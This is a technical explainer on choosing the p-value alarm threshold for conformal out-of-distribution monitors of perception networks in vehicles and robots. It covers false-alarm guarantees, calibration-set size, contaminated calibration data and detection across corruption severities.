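# Setting the p-value alarm threshold of an out-of-distribution monitor: false alarms and missed degraded inputs

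## What the monitor computes and what the threshold decides

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model's inputs or outputs while the model runs and can raise an alarm. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor raises the alarm for inputs from outside the distribution used to train and calibrate the model. Cars, aircraft and surgical robots increasingly depend on neural networks to estimate quantities such as the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and fog, blur or a faulty sensor can make those estimates badly wrong. One kind of OOD monitor computes a conformal p-value between 0 and 1 for each image and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a threshold, ε. A higher ε lets the monitor catch more degraded images but also causes more false alarms that interrupt the system.

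Safety engineers used runtime monitors long before machine learning. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a traditional monitor checks measurable quantities against experts' written safety rules. Useful rules of that kind are hard to write for the pixels of an image or the activations of a neural network, so engineers build monitors for learned perception from examples of normal data.

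In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A camera faces a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from each image, and a controller uses the estimate and the vehicle's own speed, initially 90 to 100 km/h, to set the braking force. The vehicle should stop 1 to 3 metres from the car. CARLA has a precipitation setting from 0 to 100, and the training images covered only 0 to 20. On test images from that range, the distance estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the vehicle hit the car. The simulated rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip, so the collision came entirely from errors in perception.

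### Changed appearance and changed content

Inputs can become OOD in many ways besides rain beyond the training range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also lists cameras that start to produce blurred images, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and cars designed for American roads but imported to Britain. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a scene but not the meaning of its contents. If the content itself is new, such as an animal the model has never seen standing on a clear road in good light, the shift is semantic.

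Fog or sensor noise usually alters the whole image, while an unknown object alters a patch of it, so a score that detects one can miss the other. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested this on networks trained with Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather. They took two networks designed to find unknown objects and averaged each network's uncertainty over all the pixels of an image. They compared these averages with density scores, which measure how densely the training images fill the part of a network's internal feature space where the new image falls. They evaluated both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn OOD image gets a more unusual score than a randomly drawn normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On driving images with fog, rain, snow and darkness, the density scores reached 99.9%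 and the two uncertainty averages 30% and 45%, so the averages tended to rank the bad-weather images as more normal than the normal ones. On artificial fog, the density scores reached about 85% and the averages 50% and 66%.

### From an image to an alarm

The first step is to train a scoring function, which turns an image into a single number called the nonconformity score. A higher score means a more unusual image. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tried two such functions on the braking system. The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Its score is the squared difference between the original image $z$ and the rebuilt image $z'$, or $\lVert z - z' \rVert^2$. The second, deep support vector data description, trains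 a network $\phi$ to map normal images close to a fixed centre $c$, and its score is the squared distance $\lVert \phi(z) - c \rVert^2$. Cai and Koutsoukos explain that both methods rely on a network trained only on normal images having small errors on normal images and larger errors on others, so a large error suggests that an image is unusual.

One simpler score is the average distance to the nearest training images, but it requires the vehicle to store its training set and search it for every frame. The distance-to-centre score took about 2.2 milliseconds per image in the 2020 tests, and the braking system received a new image every 50 milliseconds.

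A raw score is not enough to set a threshold. If an image scores 14.2, that number alone doesn't show whether normal images often score that high. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) write in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that anomaly scores usually rank inputs well, but practitioners then pick a cut-off by intuition or by looking at plots, without knowing how many normal inputs it will flag.

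The remedy is a calibration set of n normal inputs held out from training. Engineers compute the inputs' scores and store them in sorted order. For the braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos trained the scoring functions and the distance network on the same 8,160 images, then collected 2,040 more under the same simulator settings for calibration. The calibration images must be separate because a scoring function tends to give its own training images lower scores than new normal ones. Calibrating on the training images would therefore make ordinary new frames look abnormal. After calibration, the monitor needs only the scoring function and the n stored scores.

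At runtime the monitor scores the new image and computes its conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score}}{n + 1}$$

It raises an alarm if p ≤ ε.

Suppose n = 99, and two of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one. Then p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so the monitor raises an alarm at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05, it raises an alarm whenever four or fewer calibration scores match or exceed the new score. At ε = 0.01, it does so only when the new score exceeds all 99, because the smallest possible p-value with 99 calibration scores is 1/100.

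The two +1 terms in the formula count the new image as a member of the group. If it is normal, there are 100 normal scores in all, and the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 5 in 100 chance of ranking in the top five. The method's guarantee that a normal input raises an alarm with probability at most ε follows from this ranking argument.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new normal input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Calibration images picked at random from many drives are exchangeable with a new image picked the same way. Successive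 video frames generally are not exchangeable, because each frame resembles the one before it and so their order matters.

Published versions of the formula differ in small ways that matter to anyone who copies a threshold from a paper. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) treats small scores as unusual, so its formula counts calibration scores at or below the new input's score. Cai and Koutsoukos omit the 1 added to the numerator and the denominator, and raise an alarm only when p is strictly below ε. Their version gives 2/99, or about 0.02, in the worked example. It also gives p = 0 for an image stranger than every calibration image, which triggers an alarm at any positive threshold. The difference is slight with 2,040 calibration images, but with 99 it can determine whether the brakes get a warning.

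### How to read a p-value

A p-value of 0.03 means that a normal image would produce a value this small at most 3% of the time. The calculation assumes that the image is normal, so its result cannot be the probability that the image is normal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misreadings of statistics, lists confusing the two first among its errors about single p-values.

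The probability that an image is normal also depends on how common degraded images are, which the formula does not include. Suppose a monitor with ε = 0.05 checks 10,000 unrelated images, 100 of them degraded, and catches 90 of those 100. It also raises an alarm on about 5% of the 9,900 normal images, or 495. Roughly 85% of the 585 alarms therefore come from normal images, even though every image that raised an alarm had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

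The p-value also does not measure danger. *Null hypothesis significance testing*, a short tutorial, warns that a p-value does not indicate the size of an effect. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated street to lure a self-driving controller off its path, and ran 105 episodes with the lines in different positions. Their monitor detected the lines in every episode, but the car crashed in only 69 of them, even though the images in the other 36 were just as much OOD.

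Harmless but unusual objects can also lower the p-value. In one braking run with rain inside the training range, the p-values fell as the car approached a speed-limit sign, because the autoencoder could not reconstruct the sign accurately, and rose again after the car passed it. Dario and colleagues point out that a model may cope with some OOD inputs and fail on some inputs from its own training distribution, which the monitor can miss. An OOD monitor is at best a rough substitute for a detector of perception failures, meaning outputs whose error exceeds what the system can tolerate.

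### Four outcomes and one dial

Each input either ought to raise an alarm or is normal, and the monitor either raises one or stays silent.

| | Alarm (p ≤ ε) | Silence (p > ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Input ought to raise an alarm | Correct alarm | Miss |
| Normal input | False alarm | Correct silence |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of inputs in the upper row that raise one, and the miss rate is the share of that row that don't. The designer decides which inputs belong in the upper row. Cai and Koutsoukos include every image with a precipitation setting above 20, although an image at 21 can hardly look different from one at 20. A designer concerned only with braking might include only the images on which the distance estimate is dangerously wrong.

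In the braking system, a miss lets a false distance reach the controller. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, which according to Hodge and colleagues may be a call for human intervention or a switch to a safe fallback. People who receive too many false alarms also stop trusting the system.

Raising ε can only add alarms. Some of the new alarms come from degraded images, which lowers the miss rate, and others come from normal images, which raises the false-alarm rate. Laxhammar and Falkman drew the same conclusion in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* in 2012 and advised users to set ε according to the false-alarm rate they could accept.

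If the monitor ranks frames in the wrong order, correcting it requires a different scoring function, not a different threshold. Suppose the frame with the speed-limit sign has p = 0.03 and a frame in heavy rain has p = 0.04. Both raise an alarm at ε = 0.05, and neither does at ε = 0.01. At any ε between 0.03 and 0.04, the monitor flags the harmless frame and misses the rainy one.

The calibration set contains only normal inputs, so engineers can use it to limit false alarms before the system encounters fog, but they can't use it to estimate how many degraded inputs the monitor will miss. A score that assigned random numbers to images would still keep to its false-alarm limit at ε = 0.05, yet it would miss about 95% of degraded images. A requirement on an OOD monitor therefore has to specify both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, as Hodge and colleagues recommend, and engineers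 have to measure the detection rate on degraded data.

### Where the method comes from

Conformal p-values come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed to attach guarantees to the output of any learning algorithm. The method returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) trace the p-value formula that adds one to both the numerator and the denominator to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002, and count a 2003 method by Vovk and colleagues among the first uses for anomaly detection.

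Conformal anomaly detection took shape in ship surveillance, where an unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route may point to smuggling, piracy or a coming collision, and where human operators tire of watching. The original detector, from Laxhammar and Falkman's *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010), recomputed the scores of all earlier examples whenever a new one arrived. In the mid-2010s, Laxhammar and Falkman published an "inductive" version, which introduced the fixed calibration set and was fast enough for continuous use. It still relied on scores such as nearest-neighbour distance that scale badly to images. Cai and Koutsoukos removed this obstacle in 2020 with learned scoring networks.

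*REDACT* (2026) applies the same method in a robot locomotion controller. It divides the robot's visual input into cells and scores each cell by how far its prediction is from the median of the other cells' predictions. Each cell has its own threshold, the 99th percentile of its scores in clean runs, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.01. When a cell's score exceeds its threshold, the controller discards that cell's features and continues with the rest. Corruption that shifts all the cells' predictions together may produce little disagreement and go unnoticed. The calibration is also only approximate, since an exact guarantee would require the clean runs and later normal operation to be exchangeable.

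## What a threshold guarantees about false alarms

A normal input raises an alarm with probability at most ε, whatever the scoring function, provided that engineers fix the function before they compute the calibration scores. This guarantee requires normal inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so it no longer holds if normal conditions change after calibration. The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, so the false alarm rate of a monitor calibrated on one particular set can exceed ε.

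### The ranking argument

Pool the n calibration scores with the score of the new normal input, which gives n + 1 scores. For each input i, let $R_i$ be the number of scores in the pool at least as large as its own, including its own. The conformal p-value of the new input is then $R_{n+1}/(n+1)$, and the monitor raises an alarm when

$$R_{n+1} \le \varepsilon (n+1).$$

Since $R_{n+1}$ is a whole number, this is the same as $R_{n+1} \le l$, where l is the whole part of ε(n + 1).

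At most l of the n + 1 inputs can satisfy that condition. Every input in the group that satisfies it scores at least as high as the group's lowest-scoring member, so that member's R is at least the size of the group. Its R is also at most l, so the group has at most l members. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to belong to the group, so the new input belongs to it with probability at most l/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

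If no scores tie, the group has exactly l members and the probability is exactly l/(n + 1). Ties can only shrink the group, so the probability stays within the limit, though the monitor may raise fewer alarms. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the equivalent result for prediction sets "almost obvious".

The false-alarm probability changes only in steps of 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration inputs, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.059 both give l = 5, so they produce the same alarms. With 80 inputs and ε = 0.02, ε(n + 1) is 1.62, which rounds down to l = 1. The false-alarm probability is then 1/81, or about 1.2%, well below the 2% the designer allowed.

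No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a threshold below that gives l = 0 and the monitor never raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.01 therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs, and one of 0.001 needs at least 999. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) includes a detector with too few calibration inputs in a comparison on six image benchmarks. Its calibration set came from only 50 hand-checked images, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.01, it raised no false alarms but also detected no outliers.

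### One monitor, one calibration set

The probability in the proof covers two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to a predictor before it is calibrated or, equivalently, to the average over all possible calibrations. An installed monitor, however, uses one fixed calibration set. If that set happens to include few scenes with low sun or hard shadows, its highest scores will be too low, and ordinary images will exceed them too often for as long as the monitor uses it.

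Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with many researchers, each with a separate data set. The guarantee holds on average across the researchers, but one with an unlucky data set gets too many false alarms day after day. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) object to earlier OOD detectors because their false-alarm guarantees were averages of this kind.

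The size of the problem is easy to calculate if scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, and if the calibration inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the l-th highest calibration score, which acts as an alarm line. Let F be the installed monitor's true false-alarm rate, meaning the share of all normal inputs that score above this line. F is greater than some value x exactly when fewer than l calibration inputs came from the top-scoring share x of normal inputs. Each calibration input had probability x of coming from that share, so

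$$P(F > x) = \sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \binom{n}{j} x^j (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

A variable with these probabilities follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is l/(n + 1), which matches the ranking argument. At ε = 0.05 it gives the following values.

| Calibration inputs | l | Mean false-alarm rate | 95th percentile | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
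| 99 | 5 | 5% | 9.0% | 44% |
| 999 | 50 | 5% | 6.2% | 48% |

With 99 calibration inputs, one calibration set in twenty yields a monitor with a false-alarm rate above 9%. With ten times as much data, that figure falls to 6.2%. The chance of exceeding 5% stays close to one half as data is added, and only the size of the excess shrinks. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in engineering models, where calibration data for one region of an aircraft may be scarce and a guarantee that holds on average is little help in judging the particular predictor in use.

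The relative spread of F, the true false-alarm rate, depends mainly on l, the number of calibration scores on or above the alarm line. For small ε, the standard deviation of F is roughly $1/\sqrt{l}$ times its mean, so a lower threshold needs a larger calibration set to be equally reliable. With 1,600 calibration inputs and ε = 0.01, l is only 16, and Bates and colleagues note that a true rate above 1.5% is quite possible.

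Novello and colleagues tested the predicted Beta distribution of false-alarm rates on SVHN, a public collection of house-number photographs. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set the threshold to 0.1, and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta curve fitted to them nearly matched the predicted one. Under the predicted distribution, about 95% of the rates for sets of that size should fall between 9.4% and 10.6%.

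According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the exact distribution becomes a bound when scores can tie, and any difference from it is toward fewer false alarms. Dependence between calibration inputs is a more serious problem than ties. Suppose engineers record 99 separate scenes and keep ten nearly identical frames of each. They have 990 calibration images, but their false-alarm rate varies about as much as it would with 99. Using n = 990 in the formula would therefore understate the variation.

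### Lowering the threshold to cover an unlucky draw

A designer who wants to limit the installed monitor's own false-alarm rate has to specify the highest acceptable rate, α, and the acceptable probability, δ, that an unlucky calibration set leads to a rate above α. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) keeps the ordinary conformal p-value but compares it with a threshold lower than α, chosen so that the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

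They find the threshold by bisection, starting with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly halving it. Each step takes the midpoint a, computes l as the whole part of a(n + 1), and finds the value that a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) variable exceeds with probability δ. If this value is above α, the midpoint becomes the upper end of the interval; otherwise it becomes the lower end. The search stops when the values of l at the two ends differ by one, since no threshold between them could produce different alarms.

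For n = 99 and a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the search first tries l = 50, 25, 12, 6 and 3, all of which are too high. At l = 3, one calibration set in twenty would give a false-alarm rate above 6.2%. The search then tries l = 1, which is safe, and finally l = 2, which is also safe because one set in twenty would give a rate above 4.7%. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm at p ≤ 0.02 instead of p ≤ 0.05. With n = 999, the threshold is 0.039. The extra assurance reduces detection, because the monitor with 99 calibration inputs no longer raises an alarm for degraded images with p-values from 0.03 to 0.05.

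A shortcut formula exists, but it wastes much of the data. Vovk shows that the limit α holds with confidence 1 − δ if the threshold is at most

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}}.$$

For n = 999 this gives about 0.011, less than a third of the threshold found by bisection. For n = 99 the result is negative. Vovk also derives the exact binomial condition, which gives the same thresholds as the Beta distribution.

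A limit on the true rate still doesn't fix the number of false alarms in a short period of use. A monitor with a true rate of 5% may raise two alarms on the next 100 normal inputs, or nine. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, accounts for this second source of chance when choosing the threshold. Zwart works with classifiers that output sets of possible labels, where an error is a set that omits the true label, but the ranks behave the same way. In a simulation of a million calibration draws, each with 100 examples and a 10% error limit, an uncorrected threshold broke the limit on the next 100 cases in 41% of draws. Lowering the threshold to about 0.059 cut this to 9.6%, just within the 10% of draws that Zwart allowed. With 500 calibration examples, the threshold still had to be as low as 0.068, because more calibration data doesn't reduce the chance variation in the next 100 cases.

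### Calibration-conditional p-values

Reehorst and Schniter's search certifies one threshold, chosen in advance. Engineers often want to compare several thresholds on test data before they settle on one, and a certificate for each threshold separately doesn't cover the one they pick afterwards. Bates and colleagues solve this by changing the p-values. Their calibration-conditional p-values satisfy

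$$P\big(\text{a normal input has } p \le t \text{ with probability at most } t, \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set and the inner one is over new normal inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the engineers hold a calibration set on which every threshold keeps its promise.

The construction starts with n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 and sorted from smallest to largest. Bates and colleagues choose limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest number is below $b_1$, the second smallest is below $b_2$, and so on for all n at once. The monitor replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with $b_i$. This works because the true false-alarm rates of the n possible alarm lines have the same joint distribution as the sorted numbers.

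Many sequences of limits qualify, and they differ in how much they enlarge the small p-values that trigger alarms. One sequence, from the Simes inequality, begins with $b_1 = 1 - \delta^{2/n}$. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A cruder method adds the same amount, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, to every p-value. Here that amount is about 0.039, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 would never raise an alarm. Bates and colleagues prefer a third sequence, which they tune by simulation. It follows the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and uses tighter limits for larger ones. The simulation takes a few seconds on a personal computer, even for n = 10,000.

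Larger p-values mean fewer alarms on both normal and degraded inputs. For a single fixed threshold, this reduction shrinks toward zero under the simulated limits as the calibration set size n grows. Under the Simes limits, however, a nominal threshold of 0.05 acts like an ordinary threshold of 0.0375 or less, no matter how large the calibration set is.

The adjustment sometimes lowered the detection rate much more when Bates and colleagues tested many inputs together, using a rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to 20%. The average detection rate fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on space shuttle sensor data, from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud, and from 41.7% to 9.6% on handwritten digits. These figures probably overstate the loss for a monitor that compares one p-value at a time with a fixed threshold, because rules like the one they used can require very small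 p-values, which the adjustment increases by the largest factor.

Novello and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to published OOD scores for image classifiers. They replaced each measured false-alarm rate with a cautious estimate that holds with 99% confidence, then recalculated the AUROC, which usually fell by one to two percentage points. In one test, a score based on nearest neighbours went from 90.7% to 89.7%. The correction doesn't change how the scores rank images, so the drop measures how much the usual benchmark figures might overstate a detector's performance.

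Adjusted p-values are also useful when a monitor pools evidence from several inputs. Ordinary conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, which invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to combine them.

### How large the calibration set must be

The most cautious monitor that can still raise an alarm has l = 1, so its alarm line is the highest calibration score. Its false-alarm rate exceeds α only if none of the n calibration inputs came from the top-scoring share α of normal inputs. The probability of that is $(1-\alpha)^n$. For this to be at most δ, the calibration set needs

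$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 59 inputs for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α. Zwart states the same condition as the lowest rate that a given calibration set can certify, and Zwart's algorithm reports any request below that rate as infeasible. If the braking system's 2,040 calibration images were independent, the lowest rate they could certify would be about 0.15%.

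These numbers are about three times the resolution limit. A set of 99 inputs is enough for a threshold of 0.01 and an average false-alarm rate of 1%, but any particular monitor then has a $0.99^{99}$, or 37%, chance of exceeding that rate.

Using only the minimum of 299 calibration inputs is also a poor choice. The monitor then raises an alarm only for images stranger than every calibration image, so one odd calibration image can determine the cutoff by itself. More inputs allow a higher p-value threshold under the same certificate. The binomial formula gives these calibration set sizes for a 1% limit on the false alarm rate at 95% confidence.

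| Calibration inputs | l | Highest usable threshold (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 473 | 2 | 0.0042 |
| 913 | 5 | 0.0055 |
| 1,568 | 10 | 0.0064 |

Engineers can also freeze the threshold and measure the false-alarm rate on a second set of normal inputs, as Zwart recommends. The calibration set cannot be used for this because, without ties, exactly l − 1 of its scores lie above the alarm line, whatever the monitor's true rate. This direct check needs no fewer inputs than the certificate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 fresh normal inputs with no alarms.

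A monitor that combines several scores needs still more calibration data. Magesh and colleagues compute a p-value for each score and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Their test compares the smallest with a strict limit, the second smallest with twice that limit, and so on, and raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its limit. For five scores and a safety factor of two, the strict limit is about α/22.8, or 0.0022 at α = 0.05. The smallest p-value cannot be that low unless the calibration set has at least 456 inputs, and certifying the installed monitor takes more. In experiments with 5,000 calibration images, the measured false-alarm rates stayed below the guaranteed maximum, in some cases far below it.

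### Degraded images in the calibration set

All these calculations assume that the calibration set contains only normal inputs. A large collection of driving images may include a few foggy or blurred frames by mistake. These frames usually score high, so they increase the number of calibration scores above a new image's score, which raises the new image's p-value.

Suppose that a calibration set of 1,000 images contains 970 normal ones and 30 with heavy fog, all of which score higher than every normal image. At ε = 0.05, l is 50, and the foggy images take 30 of the top 50 places. A new normal image now raises an alarm only if it ranks among the top 20 normal images, so the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to about 2.1%. A new foggy image that outscores all the normal images but none of the 30 foggy ones in the set gets p = 31/1,001, or 0.031. With a clean calibration set, it would have had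 p = 1/971, or about 0.001, so at a threshold of 0.01 the contamination makes the monitor miss it.

Bashari and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If $n_0$ is the number of normal inputs in the calibration set and $n_1$ the number of hidden outliers, then

$$P(p \le \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon - \frac{n_1}{n_0 + 1}\,\big(1 - \varepsilon - G\big),$$

where G is the expected share of the hidden outliers with scores at or below the alarm line. If they all score above the line, G is 0 and false alarms fall the most. If G is greater than 1 − ε, contamination can raise the false-alarm rate. That could happen with a score that ranks degraded images as more normal than normal ones, as the uncertainty averages in Schmidt and colleagues' bad-weather test tended to do. The possible increase is small, though. In the example with 30 foggy images, the limit rises only from 5% to 5.15%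 even if all 30 score at the bottom.

Bashari and colleagues measured the loss of detection with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as the normal data and images from six other collections as outliers. At a threshold of ε = 0.01, with 1% of the calibration set contaminated, the average false-alarm rate was 0.8%, and a monitor with a clean calibration set would have detected 1.17 times as many outliers. With 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the ratio rose to 1.96. The loss was smaller at higher thresholds. At ε = 0.03 and 5% contamination, the ratio was 1.45. These outliers were pictures from other collections, so the figures may not apply to images degraded by fog or blur.

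Deleting the highest-scoring calibration images without looking at them raises the false-alarm rate, because some are unusual but normal. When Bashari and colleagues removed as many top-scoring images as there were outliers in the set, in the same tests, the rate rose to 1.7% at 1% contamination and 3.6% at 5%, against a target of 1%. Their remedy, Label-Trim, has a person inspect the highest-scoring images and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 50 inspections, it kept the false-alarm rate at or below 1% and, at 5% contamination, detected 1.79 times as many outliers as the untreated set did. They prove that the guarantee holds approximately if the number of inspected images is at most ε(n + 1), so a low threshold allows few inspections unless the set is large.

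### No limit on misses

None of these results bounds the miss rate, which engineers still have to measure on degraded data. Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on detection is possible without prior information about the OOD inputs that may occur.

One example is a detector that adds two scores. If a degradation raises one score by the same amount as it lowers the other, the sum can have the same distribution as on normal inputs. The detector then flags degraded inputs no more often than normal ones, even though both scores have shifted.

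Detection can vary widely at a single false-alarm rate. In one set of experiments, a detector using the same image classifier, the same score and a 10% false-alarm rate caught 97% of the images from a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes but only 42% of the house-number photographs.

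## How p-values fall as corruption gets worse

The number of degraded images a monitor catches depends heavily on corruption severity, the graded strength of a degradation such as fog, blur or noise. Light fog changes an image only slightly, and most images at this level still score within the range of the calibration images. Thicker fog usually pushes the scores up, so fewer calibration scores match or exceed a typical new score, and its p-value falls.

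Let $c_\varepsilon$ be the alarm line that the calibration set gives for a threshold ε. The detection rate at severity s is the share of images at that severity that score above the line:

$$D_s(\varepsilon) = P(\text{score at severity } s > c_\varepsilon).$$

At severity zero the images are normal, and the same formula gives the false-alarm rate.

### An illustration with normal curves

Suppose for illustration that clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that corruption adds μ to the mean without changing the spread, and that the calibration set is very large. Real scores can have any shape. Under these assumptions, the p-value of a score x is the share of clean scores above x, or 1 − Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the share below. Half of the corrupted images score above μ, so their median p-value is 1 − Φ(μ). The alarm line $c_\varepsilon$ is 1.645 for ε =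 0.05 and 2.326 for ε = 0.01, and the detection rate is $1 - \Phi(c_\varepsilon - \mu)$.

| Shift μ | Median p-value | Detection rate at ε = 0.05 | Detection rate at ε = 0.01 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5% (false alarms) | 1% (false alarms) | 4 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 26% | 9% | 17 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 64% | 37% | 27 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 91% | 75% | 16 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

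The choice between the two thresholds matters most at middling severities. At μ = 4, nearly every image scores above both lines, and at small shifts most images score below both. The difference peaks when μ is about 2, halfway between the lines, where 27 of every 100 images score above the lower line but not the higher one. A designer who cares only about dense fog can therefore use a low ε, but one who needs alarms in moderate fog would miss many more degraded images for each false alarm avoided.

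The monitor can miss many corrupted images even when the median p-value is below ε. At μ = 2 the median is 0.023, well under 0.05, but the monitor still misses 36% of the images.

### Severity sweeps and corruption suites

Engineers measure the real curve with a severity sweep. They freeze the scoring function and the calibration set, take clean images that were not used for either, and apply one corruption at several strengths to copies of those images. At each strength, they record the share of p-values at or below each candidate ε. The uncorrupted copies serve as a check because their alarm rate should be close to ε. Using the same scenes at every strength also prevents differences between scenes from being mistaken for an effect of the corruption.

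Many sweeps use a corruption suite, a fixed collection of programs that degrade images by set amounts. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the format in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which has 15 main corruptions at five levels each. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapts it to driving video, applying 12 corruptions at five levels to ten clips of about four seconds from drives in Michigan, for a total of 600 corrupted clips. Its level 1 is barely perceptible, and its level 5 substantially impairs the view. Other sweeps specify severity in physical units. *REDACT* adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 15 centimetres to a walking robot's depth readings and, in a separate test, removes up to 20% of the pixels.

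Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) includes results for uncertainty scores at all five levels of each corruption on CIFAR-10-C, a suite of small photographs. For defocus blur, AUROC was about 53% at level 2, barely better than guessing, and 70% at level 4. For Gaussian noise, it was already 70% at level 1 but only 81% at level 5. An average over a suite therefore depends on which corruptions the suite includes.

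The number of independent scenes limits how finely a sweep can resolve the curve. A detection rate of 64% measured on 100 unrelated images has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With ten images the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to distinguish most neighbouring corruption levels.

### Published curves of p-values

Few of the studies that grade corruption by severity report conformal p-values for single images. Cai and Koutsoukos plot them frame by frame in the emergency braking experiment. Their simulated rain starts at a setting between 0 and 10, then climbs by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. When the rain stayed within the training range for a whole drive, the p-values scattered between 0 and 1, as they should for normal images. In another drive, the rain passed the training limit of 20 after two seconds, and the p-values shrank as it grew heavier. But the car was also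 approaching the stopped vehicle, so the scene changed along with the rain. A single drive also cannot show the typical p-value at a given rain setting, such as 30.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports something close to a detection rate by severity, though for an image classifier. A conformal classifier computes a p-value for every possible label and keeps the labels whose p-values exceed a threshold. If it keeps none, the image fits no known class, and this result is similar to an alarm. With thresholds calibrated on clean images, the share of images left with no label rose from 14% at fog level 3 to 26% at level 5. For brightness, the share rose only from 6% to 10%, but for reduced contrast it reached 76% at level 5.

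*Conformal C2ST* (2025) applies blur and noise of adjustable strength to small photographs and uses conformal p-values to test whether two collections of images differ. These p-values describe whole collections, so a small p-value does not show that any single image would raise an alarm.

### Reading p-values from other measures

Most published sweeps report AUROC, which engineers can convert to an average p-value. Apart from the small +1 terms, a p-value is the share of clean scores at least as high as the new score. Averaged over all the corrupted images, that share is the chance that a clean image scores at least as high as a corrupted one, whereas AUROC is the chance of the reverse. If ties are rare and the calibration set is large,

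$$\text{average p-value} \approx 1 - \text{AUROC}.$$

The average p-value usually exceeds the median because a few corrupted images still look normal and have large p-values. In the illustration, μ = 2 gives an average of 0.079 and a median of 0.023.

Many papers also report FPR95, which has two definitions. In one, it is the share of corrupted images that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of clean ones, which is the miss rate at ε = 0.05. In the other, it is the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of corrupted images. This rate is the ε needed to catch that many, and it equals the 95th percentile of the corrupted images' p-values.

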